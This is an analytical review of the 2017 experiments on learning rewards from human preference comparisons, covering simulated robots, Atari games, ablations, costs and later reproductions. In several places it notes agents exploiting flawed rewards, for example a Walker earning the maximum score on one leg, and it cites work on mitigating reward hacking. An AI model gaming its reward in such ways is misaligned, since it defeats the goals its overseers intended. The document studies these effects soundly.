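In the 2017 experiments, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from the synthetic oracle did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that usually leads to high reward later. Marklund and Van Roy cite these experiments as evidence that people consider future rewards. But the oracle uses only the rewards inside each clip, so the result is not evidence about how people choose, though it may show something about how reward models generalize.

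*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the 2017 method can work even if people judge by regret. If they do, the reward model learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, a quantity called the advantage. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will end up with the same best policy as under the true reward. It may also learn faster, because it finds out immediately whether an action was a mistake. In simulations on 100 small tasks, agents did learn faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward.

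This is a better defense of the trained agent than of the reward model. The advantage depends on how the environment works, so using it as the reward in a changed environment could reward actions that no longer serve the goal. Small errors can also change what an agent does. It may prefer going round in circles to finishing if the best actions get slightly more than 0, or be too eager to finish if they get slightly less. Christiano and colleagues probably avoided most of this bias by removing the endings of episodes.

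People's answers also depend on what researchers ask them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer participants toward either formula in a similar driving game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers toward summed reward, though the effect was small and each group had only nine people. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a clearer effect. But on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained to use summed reward rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained to use regret rated theirs at 6.3. The researchers also taught the rules in one game and tested people in another. In that test, summed reward fitted the answers of people trained to use it less well than regret fitted the answers of untrained people.

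The instructions given to the contractors in 2017 pushed them toward judging clips by summed reward. They were told to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left. For a robot arm reaching for a target, the researchers also told them that staying at a middling distance throughout was better than being near for a while and then far away. The contractors' judgments may therefore have been closer to the formula than those of the participants in the van experiment. But wording had only a small effect in 2025, so instructions alone probably did not make the judgments match the formula.

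The gap cannot appear in experiments with a synthetic oracle, because the oracle compares clips by their summed true reward. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short clips. In a deterministic environment, summed reward and regret favor the same trajectory when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. Christiano and colleagues used short clips with both the oracle and people, so only their runs with people test the method on judgments that may not follow the formula.

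## The 2017 experiments with simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. In Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer (a jointed body in a fluid), the robot has to travel to the right. In Reacher, an arm has to keep its tip close to a target. In the other two, a cart on a track has to keep a single or double pendulum upright. The single pendulum is about as hard as the tasks in earlier work on human preferences, and the researchers included it for comparison.

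The true rewards in all eight tasks are simple functions of distances, positions and speeds. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a reward model simpler than a neural network could have learned them. They used a network so that the same method would work for goals without a simple formula.

### Hiding the goal from the agent

The researchers first had to change the tasks, because the standard versions reveal part of the goal by ending some episodes early. According to the *Hopper* documentation page for Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, an episode stops by default if the robot's torso sinks below 0.7 meters or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

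If episodes end when the robot falls, the agent can learn to balance even though nobody has compared any clips. Suppose an untrained reward model predicts 0.5 at every step, whatever the robot does. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, every policy earns 500 and the agent has nothing to learn from. If the episode stops when the robot falls, a robot that falls after 20 steps earns 10, while one that stays up throughout earns 500, so the agent will learn to stay up.

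The same problem affects adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network tries to tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's and the agent earns reward for fooling it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that these methods implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. One common reward formula is −log(1 − D), where D is the second network's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the demonstrator. This reward is always positive, so even a clumsy imitation with a D of 0.1 earns about 0.1 per step, whereas an agent that falls over and ends the episode earns nothing more.

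By default, imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, does not run the 2017 method on tasks whose length varies. Its documentation cites an experiment in which an adversarial method reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations. It also notes that in CartPole, a pole-balancing task that ends when the pole falls, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative.

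Christiano and colleagues stopped ending episodes early when the robot left the permitted range and applied a penalty instead. The agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. Some tasks, such as Half-Cheetah, already had a fixed length.

The researchers also removed the penalties for large torques, the twisting forces that the motors apply at the joints. A person watching a clip can see how a robot moves but not how hard its motors are working, so they can't judge torque. The size of this change depends on the task. In the current version of Hopper, the torque penalty is at most 0.003 points per step, compared with 1 point for staying upright. In Gymnasium's Ant, a robot that uses all eight motors at full strength loses 4 points per step and gains only 1 for keeping its body at a suitable height.

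Without the penalty, training discourages wasteful or jerky movements only if they slow the agent down or look bad. The change made the test fairer to the method, but it also removed a part of the goal that people could not have taught from these videos. To train a robot to save electricity, a company would have to show energy use on the screen or add a penalty by hand.

### How many comparisons the agents needed

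For each task, the researchers trained agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from the synthetic oracle, and one agent on 700 answers from people. At the contractors' average pace, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. As a baseline, the researchers trained agents directly on the true reward with the same learning algorithm, TRPO.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched the baseline's average performance on all eight tasks, but their training was less stable and their results varied more. Christiano and colleagues published learning curves rather than a table of final scores, so there is no single figure for the remaining gap.

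Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, 700 human answers helped about as much as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. Some of the difference may have come from how the researchers organized the work rather than from people's judgment. In Hopper, for example, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule. The results for Reacher and Half-Cheetah are weak evidence about non-experts, since one of the paper's authors judged those clips.

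Later researchers found the method less successful on other robot tasks. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) re-implemented it with PPO, a newer algorithm from the same family as TRPO, and tested it on a simulated running cheetah, two-legged walker and four-legged robot from the DeepMind Control Suite. Even with 2,100 synthetic comparisons, the agents did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' own method needed 1,400 comparisons to match its baseline.

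Lee and colleagues used different tasks and a different learning algorithm from those in the 2017 experiment. They also used the older method as a baseline that their own method was meant to beat, although they gave the older method more comparisons. Their results still suggest that 700 comparisons were enough in 2017 partly because of the tasks.

### Why a learned reward can work better than the true one

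Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons slightly outperformed the baseline. This surprised the researchers, because the oracle's answers contained no information beyond the true reward.

"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" suggested that the learned reward was better shaped than the true one, meaning that it gave the agent more guidance on the way to the goal. For example, Hopper has to bend its leg before it can leap. The true reward for bending is low because the robot is hardly moving forward yet. But a clip that shows a bend followed by a leap will often win its comparison, and because the reward model has to explain this with a sum of rewards over the whole clip, it may give some of the credit to the bend. An agent trained on this reward would then learn immediately that bending is useful, whereas an agent trained on the true reward has to discover by trial and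 error that bending leads to the leap.

The conference version of the paper adds two less interesting explanations. The difference may also come from subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards, or from the bonus for unpredictable actions. Christiano and colleagues describe adding this bonus when agents learned from the reward model, so those agents may have explored more than the baseline. The paper reports no experiment that separates the three explanations, so the small advantage is only weak evidence that learned rewards are better shaped.

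The evidence for shaping is stronger in Ant, where human answers worked significantly better than synthetic ones. The researchers had told contractors to prefer the clip in which the four-legged robot was standing upright. If neither robot was upright, contractors were to choose the clip in which the robot's center was higher. Speed mattered only if both robots were upright or both had fallen.

The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found it less useful. Such a bonus can fail to reward partial progress toward standing up. In Gymnasium's current version of the task, the robot receives 1 point per step as long as the center of its torso is between 0.2 and 1 meter above the ground. A robot that has slumped to 0.3 meters therefore gets the same bonus as one standing properly at the starting height of 0.75 meters. Contractors following the instructions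 would prefer a robot at 0.5 meters to one at 0.3, so their answers would reward that progress. The bonus in the modified 2017 task may have differed in detail.

This result shows that a sentence of plain English can sometimes improve on a reward function that experts wrote for a standard benchmark. It does not show that people are better judges than a program, because the contractors and the oracle used different criteria, and the researchers themselves wrote the better one, which the contractors used. A program that applied the same rule about standing upright might have taught Ant equally well. Luck may also have played a part, since the comparison is between a single run with people and an average of five runs with the oracle.

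### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

The method was meant to teach behavior for which no reward function exists, so the researchers also used it, with the same settings, to teach Hopper to do backflips. Hopper has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The standard rules would have ended its episode after the first 11 degrees of the flip.

The feedback consisted of about 900 comparisons and took less than an hour. OpenAI reported that the agent meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time. The 900 pairs of clips add up to 45 minutes of video, or roughly 1% of that experience. The trained robot consistently flipped backward, landed upright and flipped again.

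For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. An agent trained on it also learned to flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". In the notation of their code, the function is

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Gymnasium lists what each of Hopper's measurements means, which makes it possible to work out the terms:

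- **backroll** is the speed at which the torso is rotating backward, in radians per second. It is negative if the torso rotates forward.
- **height** is the height of the torso in meters.
- **vel_act** multiplies the torque at each of the three joints by the speed at which that joint is turning, then adds up the results. This is roughly the power of the motors. It is positive when they drive the joints in the direction they are already moving, and negative when they act as brakes.
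- **backslide** is the speed at which the robot is moving backward, in meters per second.

Suppose the robot is rotating backward at 5 radians per second at a height of 1.5 meters, with a vel_act of 2 and a backward drift of 1 meter per second. The expression in brackets is 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.7, so the reward for that step is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5. If the robot rotated forward at the same speed and nothing else changed, the reward would be −8.5.

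Because the function multiplies everything by the backward rotation, backroll, a robot that jumps without rotating gets no reward. The other terms increase the reward for rotating while high up, pushing hard and traveling backward. The sum of backroll by itself over an episode measures how far the robot has turned, so more flips bring more reward.

The function doesn't directly reward landing upright or moving gracefully. A bad fall probably makes the next flip harder to start, so the agent has an indirect incentive to land well. But rolling backward along the ground would also earn reward. The programmers would have had to notice each such fault and find a formula to correct it, whereas a person comparing clips can just choose the better-looking flip.

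OpenAI's hand-written reward function for the backflip fits in a few lines and works, so Christiano and colleagues overstated the difficulty of that behavior when they wrote that it was unclear how to design a reward function for their new behaviors by hand. The comparison suggests that human feedback was faster and gave a better result, but it covers only one attempt of each kind, and the people who judged the elegance of the flips had developed the method. The two hours also don't include the time it took to build the system for collecting comparisons. Others could soon reuse that system, because OpenAI announced in *Gathering human feedback* that it was releasing code for the method and a web app for comparing clips.

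In 2021, Lee and colleagues taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. Their agent first explored without feedback, earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it had already visited, so the first clips people saw showed varied movements instead of random twitching. The agent also stored all its past experience and recalculated the rewards whenever the reward model changed, so, unlike the 2017 agents, it could keep learning from old attempts. The drop in comparisons is only a rough measure of progress, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves, as in 2017, and the two backflips have no common score.

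### Walking on one leg

The 2017 researchers also taught Half-Cheetah to move forward while standing on one leg. This took 800 comparisons and less than an hour. The built-in reward would not have taught this gait reliably, because that reward depends on the robot's speed and not on how many legs it uses.

As with the backflip, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching videos. The videos show that the method can produce these behaviors, but the researchers did not report how often a flip failed or how long the robot could stay on one leg. They also did not ask anyone outside the project to rate the results.

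Watching a simulated robot can also reveal faults that its score doesn't reflect. Lee and colleagues trained a two-legged Walker on the hand-written reward from the DeepMind Control Suite, and it learned to walk using only one leg but still got the maximum score. With 200 human comparisons, they trained it to walk on both legs.

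## The 2017 experiments with Atari games

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on seven Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They took the set from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2013 DeepMind paper, so they did not pick the games to suit their method. The results were more mixed than on the robot tasks, even though the agents received several times as many comparisons.

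### Seven games without a score

For each game, contractors made 5,500 comparisons to train one agent, which played for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours at 15 steps per second. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the contractors saw 275,000 steps (5,500 × 2 × 25), or slightly fewer if any clips overlapped. This is about five hours of video and at most 0.55% of the agent's experience.

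This agrees with the paper's figure of "less than 1%". But Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract for the conference proceedings, and Leike and colleagues gave the same number in DeepMind's announcement. For a run of 50 million steps, 0.1% would mean only 1,000 comparisons.

After the initial 500 comparisons, contractors made 5,000 more, about half of them in the first quarter of training if they kept to the planned schedule.

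The researchers blacked out the score, which a reward model could have learned to read. They also blacked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, presumably because these reveal progress almost as directly.

The agents received no signal when a game ended, so each agent's 50 million steps formed one continuous episode. Dying therefore did little to lower the score. A player who gets shot in Space Invaders loses no points, and after the last life a new game begins with new enemies to shoot. To discourage dying, the researchers had the synthetic oracle count the end of a game as a penalty, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. They added no penalty in Pong, probably because every lost point there already counts as −1.

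Contractors applied a similar rule. According to their instructions, a clip that shows the agent dying is "definitely bad", while a clip that starts after its death counts as average play.

The paper's appendix is unclear about whether the agents received a signal when they lost a life. Christiano and colleagues write that the agents received none, but they also list a standard Atari setting under which every lost life ends an episode. Perhaps this setting applied only to the agents that trained on the true reward, which would have given those agents slightly more information than the others.

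The researchers also clipped the game's rewards to between −1 and 1, a common practice for Atari, so an enemy worth many points counted no more than an enemy worth one point.

### How many synthetic comparisons?

Both versions of the paper contain a sentence that compares the 5,500 human judgments with runs on "350, 700, or 1400 synthetic queries". These numbers can't be right for Atari, because the agents started with 500 comparisons, which rules out a run with 350, and the results that follow are for 3,300 synthetic comparisons. The section on robots has almost the same sentence with the same three numbers, which fit there, so the authors probably copied it and changed only the number of human judgments.

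Judging from the other numbers in the paper, the researchers probably did runs with 3,300 and 5,500 synthetic comparisons. They used 5,500 when they tested variants of the method on Atari. They also compared human judgments with "40% fewer" synthetic ones, and 40% fewer than 5,500 is 3,300.

### Scores with the synthetic oracle

The baseline was again an agent trained on the true reward, this time with A2C. Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs for the baseline and for each number of synthetic comparisons.

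The method did best in Pong and BeamRider, a game in which the player shoots at approaching ships. With only 3,300 comparisons, the agents matched or came close to the baseline.

In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agents eventually got near the baseline but learned more slowly. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers and must not run out of air. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pile of blocks to change their color while avoiding enemies and the edge.

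Agents improved a good deal in Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched the baseline in either game. In Space Invaders, they often got past the first level. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of blocks, they reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

These results show that the answers to a few thousand questions can replace most of the information in a game's score, at least when the answers are always correct. They also show that the method's success depends heavily on the game. Christiano and colleagues do not explain why Pong needed so few comparisons while Breakout, which also involves hitting a ball with a paddle, remained far from solved.

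OpenAI published videos of agents trained on human feedback. A bar beside the picture shows how much the reward model predicts a person would approve of the current behavior. The model had learned to anticipate rewards in Pong and Breakout, and to assign reward to oxygen in Seaquest. Such early rewards may have guided the agents better than the built-in score. But the clips were selected, and OpenAI did not measure how often the predictions were sensible.

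### Why people's answers taught the agents less

In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 comparisons from contractors worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, which is 40% fewer.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, the first of which is human error. A contractor who spends three to five seconds on a pair of clips will sometimes press the wrong key or fail to notice a shot. The method allows for some random answers, which limits the effect of these mistakes, but a wrong answer still wastes a question.

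The contractors who worked on the same run may also have disagreed with each other, whereas the oracle always applies the same rule. The guide for Seaquest lists shooting fish and picking up divers as good, but it doesn't rank them. If one contractor prefers the clip with the diver and another the clip with the fish, the reward model receives contradictory answers for similar pairs of clips.

The third reason is that contractors worked at uneven rates, which can concentrate their judgments on a narrow range of situations. A run took about a day, and the agent played roughly two million steps per hour. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and could start 30 minutes early or late, a difference of about a million steps. If several contractors judge 1,000 pairs in one hour and nobody works for the next five, a third of the 3,000 comparisons used to train the reward model come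 from that single hour of play. The agent then plays another ten million steps without new feedback. A long gap carries some of the same risk as freezing the reward model, which led to endless rallies in Pong.

The researchers point out that better organization could reduce the disagreements and the gaps, so the 40% figure is not inherent to using people. They did not vary the causes separately, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

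Their list omits another likely cause. The oracle chooses clips by the same rewards that the researchers use to grade the agent, whereas contractors rely on a short written guide and their own sense of good play. A contractor might reasonably prefer a clip in which the agent dodges a shot to one in which it hits an enemy and then drifts into danger, and the oracle's choice may differ. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect the contractors' different idea of good play.

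The estimate is also rough because each game had only one run with human feedback, and results can vary widely between runs. Matthew Rahtz, who spent about eight months reproducing the 2017 method as a side project, gives an example in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). His simplest test was to train a dot to move to the center of a square. He had settings that worked, but when he ran them three more times, only one run succeeded. His code was not the original, and an established implementation may be more stable. Still, a single Atari run that fell slightly behind the oracle's average could easily have come out ahead if repeated.

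### Q\*bert

The clearest failure with human feedback was Q\*bert, where the agent never learned to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. Agents trained on the oracle's judgments of equally short clips came close to the baseline, so the clips contained enough information, but people probably couldn't extract it in the time they had. A 1.7-second clip starts mid-game and has room for very few hops. In each of the two clips, a contractor has to find the player, notice which blocks change color and check for enemies.

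The instructions may have made this worse by asking contractors to answer "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. That rule saves questions in a game like Pong, but in Q\*bert it may have sometimes led contractors to guess instead of answering "can't tell", which the reward model would have ignored.

In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". This is harsher than the paper's assessment and can't apply to the runs with oracle feedback, in which agents learned both games to some degree. It may describe the runs with human feedback, but the paper does not discuss the one in Breakout separately.

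### Enduro, where people beat the score

In Enduro, a racing game where the player must overtake other cars, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward.

The baseline struggled because an agent that steers and accelerates at random seldom passes a car. Until it does, it earns no reward and cannot learn that driving up behind a car is better than driving slowly. The oracle had the same problem, because if the agent passes no cars in either clip, both sums are zero and the oracle reports a tie, even if the agent is catching up with other cars in one clip and has crashed in the other. An agent that has yet to pass a car will therefore produce many ties. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of the data, and note that ties are informative only as long as they are not too common.

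A person can tell these two clips apart. The researchers had told contractors to prefer passing as many cars as possible and not being passed, but the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing. The reward model could then learn that catching up is good, which gave the agent a reason to drive faster. Driving faster brought it close to other cars more often, and it sometimes passed them. According to OpenAI, the agents also learned to recover from crashes.

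In the paper's published reviews (NIPS, 2017), one reviewer suspected that people judge clips by something like value, meaning the reward they expect to follow, and that this may help when learning from preferences outperforms learning from the true reward. Enduro fits this suggestion, because a car that is about to overtake has earned nothing yet but is in a promising position. Judging by expected reward departs from the summed-reward formula, but it was useful in Enduro.

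The victory on Enduro was over only one learning algorithm, A2C. Christiano and colleagues describe the result as comparable to what DQN achieves when trained on the game's own score. DQN learns to estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) later built their agent on it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Human feedback therefore made up for a weakness in how A2C explores, but it did not take the agent beyond what reinforcement learning could already do with the score. DeepMind's announcement calls the Enduro results "superhuman", but the paper compares the agents only with other agents.

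A programmer could probably have achieved a similar benefit by adding a small reward for speed. But the contractors provided this guidance without anyone first diagnosing the problem, which is an advantage when nobody knows why an agent is stuck.

### Driving level with other cars

The researchers also used Enduro to teach an agent to stay level with other cars. The game's score rewards passing them, so any success had to come from the comparisons.

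The researchers gave the feedback themselves, as they did for the backflip. They made about 1,300 comparisons, which would take the contractors one to two hours at their usual pace, and the agent trained for only 4 million frames. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so the clips total about 65,000 steps. That is at least 1.6% of the agent's experience, more than the "less than 1%" stated in the paper.

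In Enduro, the trained agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of the episode, but changes in the background confused it. The game's scenery changes as the race goes on, and a short training run may have included few judged clips from the later scenes. Either the policy or the reward model could therefore have been at fault, and Christiano and colleagues do not say which.

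The written instructions for this task also allowed the agent to have no other cars around, so an agent could satisfy them by finding an empty stretch of road and staying there. The videos show the agent driving beside other cars, but the researchers had no true reward to score the two strategies differently, and they did not report how often the agent used each.

At least one person outside the original team reproduced this behavior. Rahtz's code repository lists an agent that learned from human preferences to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, and another that learned Pong from synthetic preferences. The Enduro result is better evidence than another video from the original team would be, because Rahtz wrote his own implementation and gave his agent new feedback.

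## What the 2017 experiments did and did not show

Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts of the 2017 method mattered, training further agents with one part removed or replaced. All of these agents learned from the synthetic oracle, with 700 comparisons on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. With minor exceptions, the published curves average five runs per robot task and three per game. Because the oracle never makes mistakes, the study can't show which parts help when human judges make mistakes.

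### Removing one part at a time

The most doubtful part of the method was how it chose which pairs of clips to ask people about. On some tasks, agents learned better when the program picked pairs at random than when it picked pairs on which the three reward models disagreed. Matthew Rahtz later reproduced the method using random pairs and a single reward model. According to his code repository, early experiments had suggested that training was more likely to succeed with random pairs. He wondered whether asking about the most uncertain clips uses too many questions on strange behavior and too few on common situations.

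Choosing pairs by disagreement can also help. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of choosing pairs with PEBBLE, their successor to the 2017 method, on a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten runs, choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random, even with an oracle that called nearly equal clips a tie, although the uncertain pairs produced more ties than random ones. Whether disagreement is worth measuring seems to depend on the task and the rest of the method.

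The effect of the ensemble itself is harder to judge. A single reward model gives no disagreement by which to choose questions, so the agents trained with one model also got random questions. To isolate the effect of averaging three models, these agents have to be compared with those that had three models and random questions, not with the full method. Christiano and colleagues plot the curves for both platforms but do not discuss them, saying only that the ensemble had helped in early experiments.

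"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" also plots results without the penalty on large weights, but without discussing them. The label "no regularization" is misleading for Atari, because the reward model there kept its dropout. Rahtz got agents to learn Pong and Enduro with dropout, a single reward model and no weight penalty, so at least those two games don't require an ensemble or the penalty.

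The ablation study did not test the assumption that 10% of answers are random. Christiano and colleagues list this assumption, along with the ensemble and the penalty, among the changes that helped in early experiments, but a test using an oracle that never makes mistakes could not have shown its value.

The clearest result was that agents performed poorly if all their comparisons dated from the start of training, because the reward model then captured only part of the true reward. The exact timing of later comparisons seems to matter much less. In most of the environments Lee and colleagues tested, it made little difference whether PEBBLE collected comparisons at a constant, falling or rising rate. Rahtz also used a constant rate and reached his goals.

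### Clips against frames, comparisons against scores

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also replaced the clips with single time steps. They would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results this way. They did not try single steps on Atari, where the reward model needs four consecutive frames.

The reward model learned more from each comparison when the clips were longer, but less per frame. The best length therefore depends on how long people take to judge. The researchers found that raters needed a while to understand the situation in even a very short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to use the shortest clips in this linear range. They published no timings, so other researchers can't work out from the paper how long clips should be for a new task.

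To test comparisons against scores, the researchers trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward by minimizing the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a comparison shows only which clip is better and not by how much.

Christiano and colleagues think comparisons worked better than scores on the simulated robot tasks because the size of the rewards varies so much. Suppose two early clips of a stumbling robot earn 2 and 6 points, while clips from late in training earn about 300. If a model trained to predict these scores is 10% off on a late clip, the squared error is 900. If it mixes up the two early clips, the squared errors total only 32. Training will mostly correct predictions for the large totals and may neglect the small difference that a beginner needs to learn from. With comparisons, ordering the two early clips correctly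 counts as much as ordering two late ones.

The Atari rewards were clipped, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Comparisons and scores gave quite different results there, but neither was consistently better. The evidence for comparisons over scores therefore comes from the robot tasks, and even that might be weaker if someone found a good way to rescale the scores. Clipping would not work for those tasks, because the relative size of the rewards matters for learning to move.

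The researchers used comparisons mainly because they found that people give them more consistently than scores. The paper gives no measurements of this, and the ablation study doesn't test it because the oracle's scores are always exact. Some of the missing evidence could come from studies like *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which tests pairwise comparisons against other kinds of feedback on simulated robots, using both correct and deliberately corrupted answers.

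### One run per task, and a written guide

Each result for an agent trained on human feedback comes from a single run. Contractors gave the feedback for 13 of the 15 benchmark tasks, and the researchers gave it for the other two and for all three new behaviors.

Single runs can't show whether people or the oracle taught a particular task better. The evidence that agents can learn from people's comparisons at all is much stronger, because they did so on most of the 15 tasks, and luck is unlikely to explain so many successes.

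The claim that non-experts taught the agents needs qualifying, because the contractors worked from a written guide. In Hopper, the first priority was "for the center of the robot to move to the right", with the center defined as the joint closest to the pointy end. If two clips were about equal, the contractor was to choose the one in which the center was higher. The hidden true reward likewise depends mainly on forward speed and staying upright. The guide for BeamRider reads "shoot enemy ships (good), and don't get shot (very bad)", which is close to the game's own scoring plus the penalty that the oracle applied when a game ended. For the pendulum, the guide also covered clips in which the pendulum was off the side of the screen.

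The researchers set the goal and described it in a sentence or two, and the contractors applied that description to hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. The contractors also played each Atari game before judging it, so they knew more or less what the researchers would grade.

This result is still useful because nobody had to translate the sentence into code. That is easy for "move to the right", since the simulator reports the robot's speed. It would be much harder for "scramble an egg", but a contractor could judge clips of that just as well. The experiment shows that people who know nothing about machine learning can convey a goal written in English by judging clips, even though the agent is not given the text.

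The experiment doesn't show that non-experts can decide what an agent should do, notice that a written goal is wrong, or agree on a goal that nobody has written down for them. The Enduro result comes closest to showing this, since contractors gave credit for catching up with other cars although the guide mentioned only passing them. The researchers could have tested this properly by letting contractors invent a behavior and teach it without a guide, then asking other people whether the agent was doing it.

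### What the comparisons cost

Christiano and colleagues claim that reducing the number of human comparisons brings diminishing returns. They base this on a footnote that estimates the cost per Atari game at about $25 for computing and about $36 for labor. The computing estimate covers about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which costs about $700 a month. The labor estimate covers about five hours of judging 5,000 pairs.

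The arithmetic gives limited support to the claim that reducing the number of comparisons brings diminishing returns. If a method needed a hundred times as many comparisons, labor would cost $3,600, and cutting that to $36 would save 98% of the total bill. Making the comparisons free would then save only 59% of the remaining $61, because computing would still cost $25.

The figure of five hours of labor for 5,000 comparisons is low. It works out to 3.6 seconds per comparison, but the contractors averaged between three and five seconds. At five seconds each, the comparisons would take about seven hours and cost $50. The figure also leaves out the time contractors spent playing the games and waiting for new clips when the server ran out, and the time researchers spent organizing the work.

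Rahtz was slower, taking about an hour to make his first 500 comparisons in Enduro, or seven seconds each. At that pace, 5,000 would take ten hours and cost $72. In his repository, he describes labeling speed as the main bottleneck. A complete run took about two and a half hours, but only half an hour if he reused saved comparisons. Needing fewer comparisons would have made his experiments much faster, regardless of what the comparisons cost in wages.

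The relative cost of labor and computing also depends on the task. Suppose the judges are specialists who earn $60 an hour and need two minutes per comparison. Then 5,000 comparisons cost $10,000, and halving the number of comparisons would save far more than getting the computing for free. The agent's own experience also becomes expensive with a physical robot. A computer can simulate the 926 hours of an Atari run in a day, but a robot would need more than five weeks of continuous operation to gather as much experience. The claim of diminishing returns therefore holds for fast simulations that people earning the minimum wage can judge at a glance.

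The estimate also covers only one successful run. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz reports spending about $850 in total on computing, part of it on repeating unstable runs.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

*rl-teacher*, the code that OpenAI released in 2017, contains fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the learning agents. Its documentation takes users through a check on a version of Hopper. They first train an agent on the true reward, then another on 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and compare the two learning curves.

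The package also includes videos of agents that learned tricks from human feedback, such as a tap-dancing Half-Cheetah and a ballet-dancing Walker. Max Harms, who wrote much of the code but was not an author of the 2017 paper, trained the Walker. According to the documentation, all the videos are cherry-picked, and it gives no table of scores. The package is a tool for reproducing the results rather than an independent confirmation of them, because it comes from one of the original laboratories.

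Rahtz, working independently, reached all three of his goals (the moving dot, Pong and driving level with other cars in Enduro), but he made Enduro easier by adding a time limit so that the weather never changed. This avoided the 2017 agent's problem with changing backgrounds but did not solve it.

The project took far longer than the three months he had planned. Getting the method to work in the simplest environment took four times as long as writing the first version of the code. Training failed for a couple of months because he had normalized the rewards and the pixel data incorrectly. The reward model predicted preferences accurately the whole time, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

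Another bug in Rahtz's code involved dropout. The reward model processes both clips of a pair with the same network, so dropout should switch off the same units for each clip, but his code switched off different ones. When he corrected this, training broke down completely, although the model's predictions were exactly as accurate as before. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is thus a poor guide to whether an agent can learn from it. This matters because accuracy is the obvious thing to check on a task with no true reward.

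Rahtz also doubted whether his reward model had learned a general idea of good driving. In Enduro, his answers covered nearly every position a car can have on the track, so the network might have memorized them. In Pong, he noticed that the model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, even though it had learned only from the score. This supports the suggestion that learned rewards can guide an agent better than the true ones, but he based the observation only on looking at a graph.

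Later researchers re-implemented the method as a baseline for their own methods and published its scores. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) compared it on five robot tasks with PPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, it scored about 300 on Swimmer, while PPO scored 150. It beat PPO by roughly 500 points on Walker, and the two were about level on Hopper and Half-Cheetah.

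These results agree with those of 2017, but they provide little evidence about human feedback. Cao and colleagues used a synthetic oracle to imitate people's preferences, and the screen they built for human judges showed the rewards next to the clips. A weak baseline may also partly explain the result on Swimmer. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, report an average of 298 for an expert policy on a task of the same name, though the two versions may differ. Their software library includes the 2017 method, but their published benchmark scores cover only four other algorithms.

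The re-implementation in *B-Pref* did less well. Lee and colleagues ran it ten times on each of four robot tasks and measured its results as a share of what PPO achieved with the true reward. It learned fairly efficiently when the oracle answered correctly, but often did poorly when the oracle made mistakes, such as reversing 10% of its answers.

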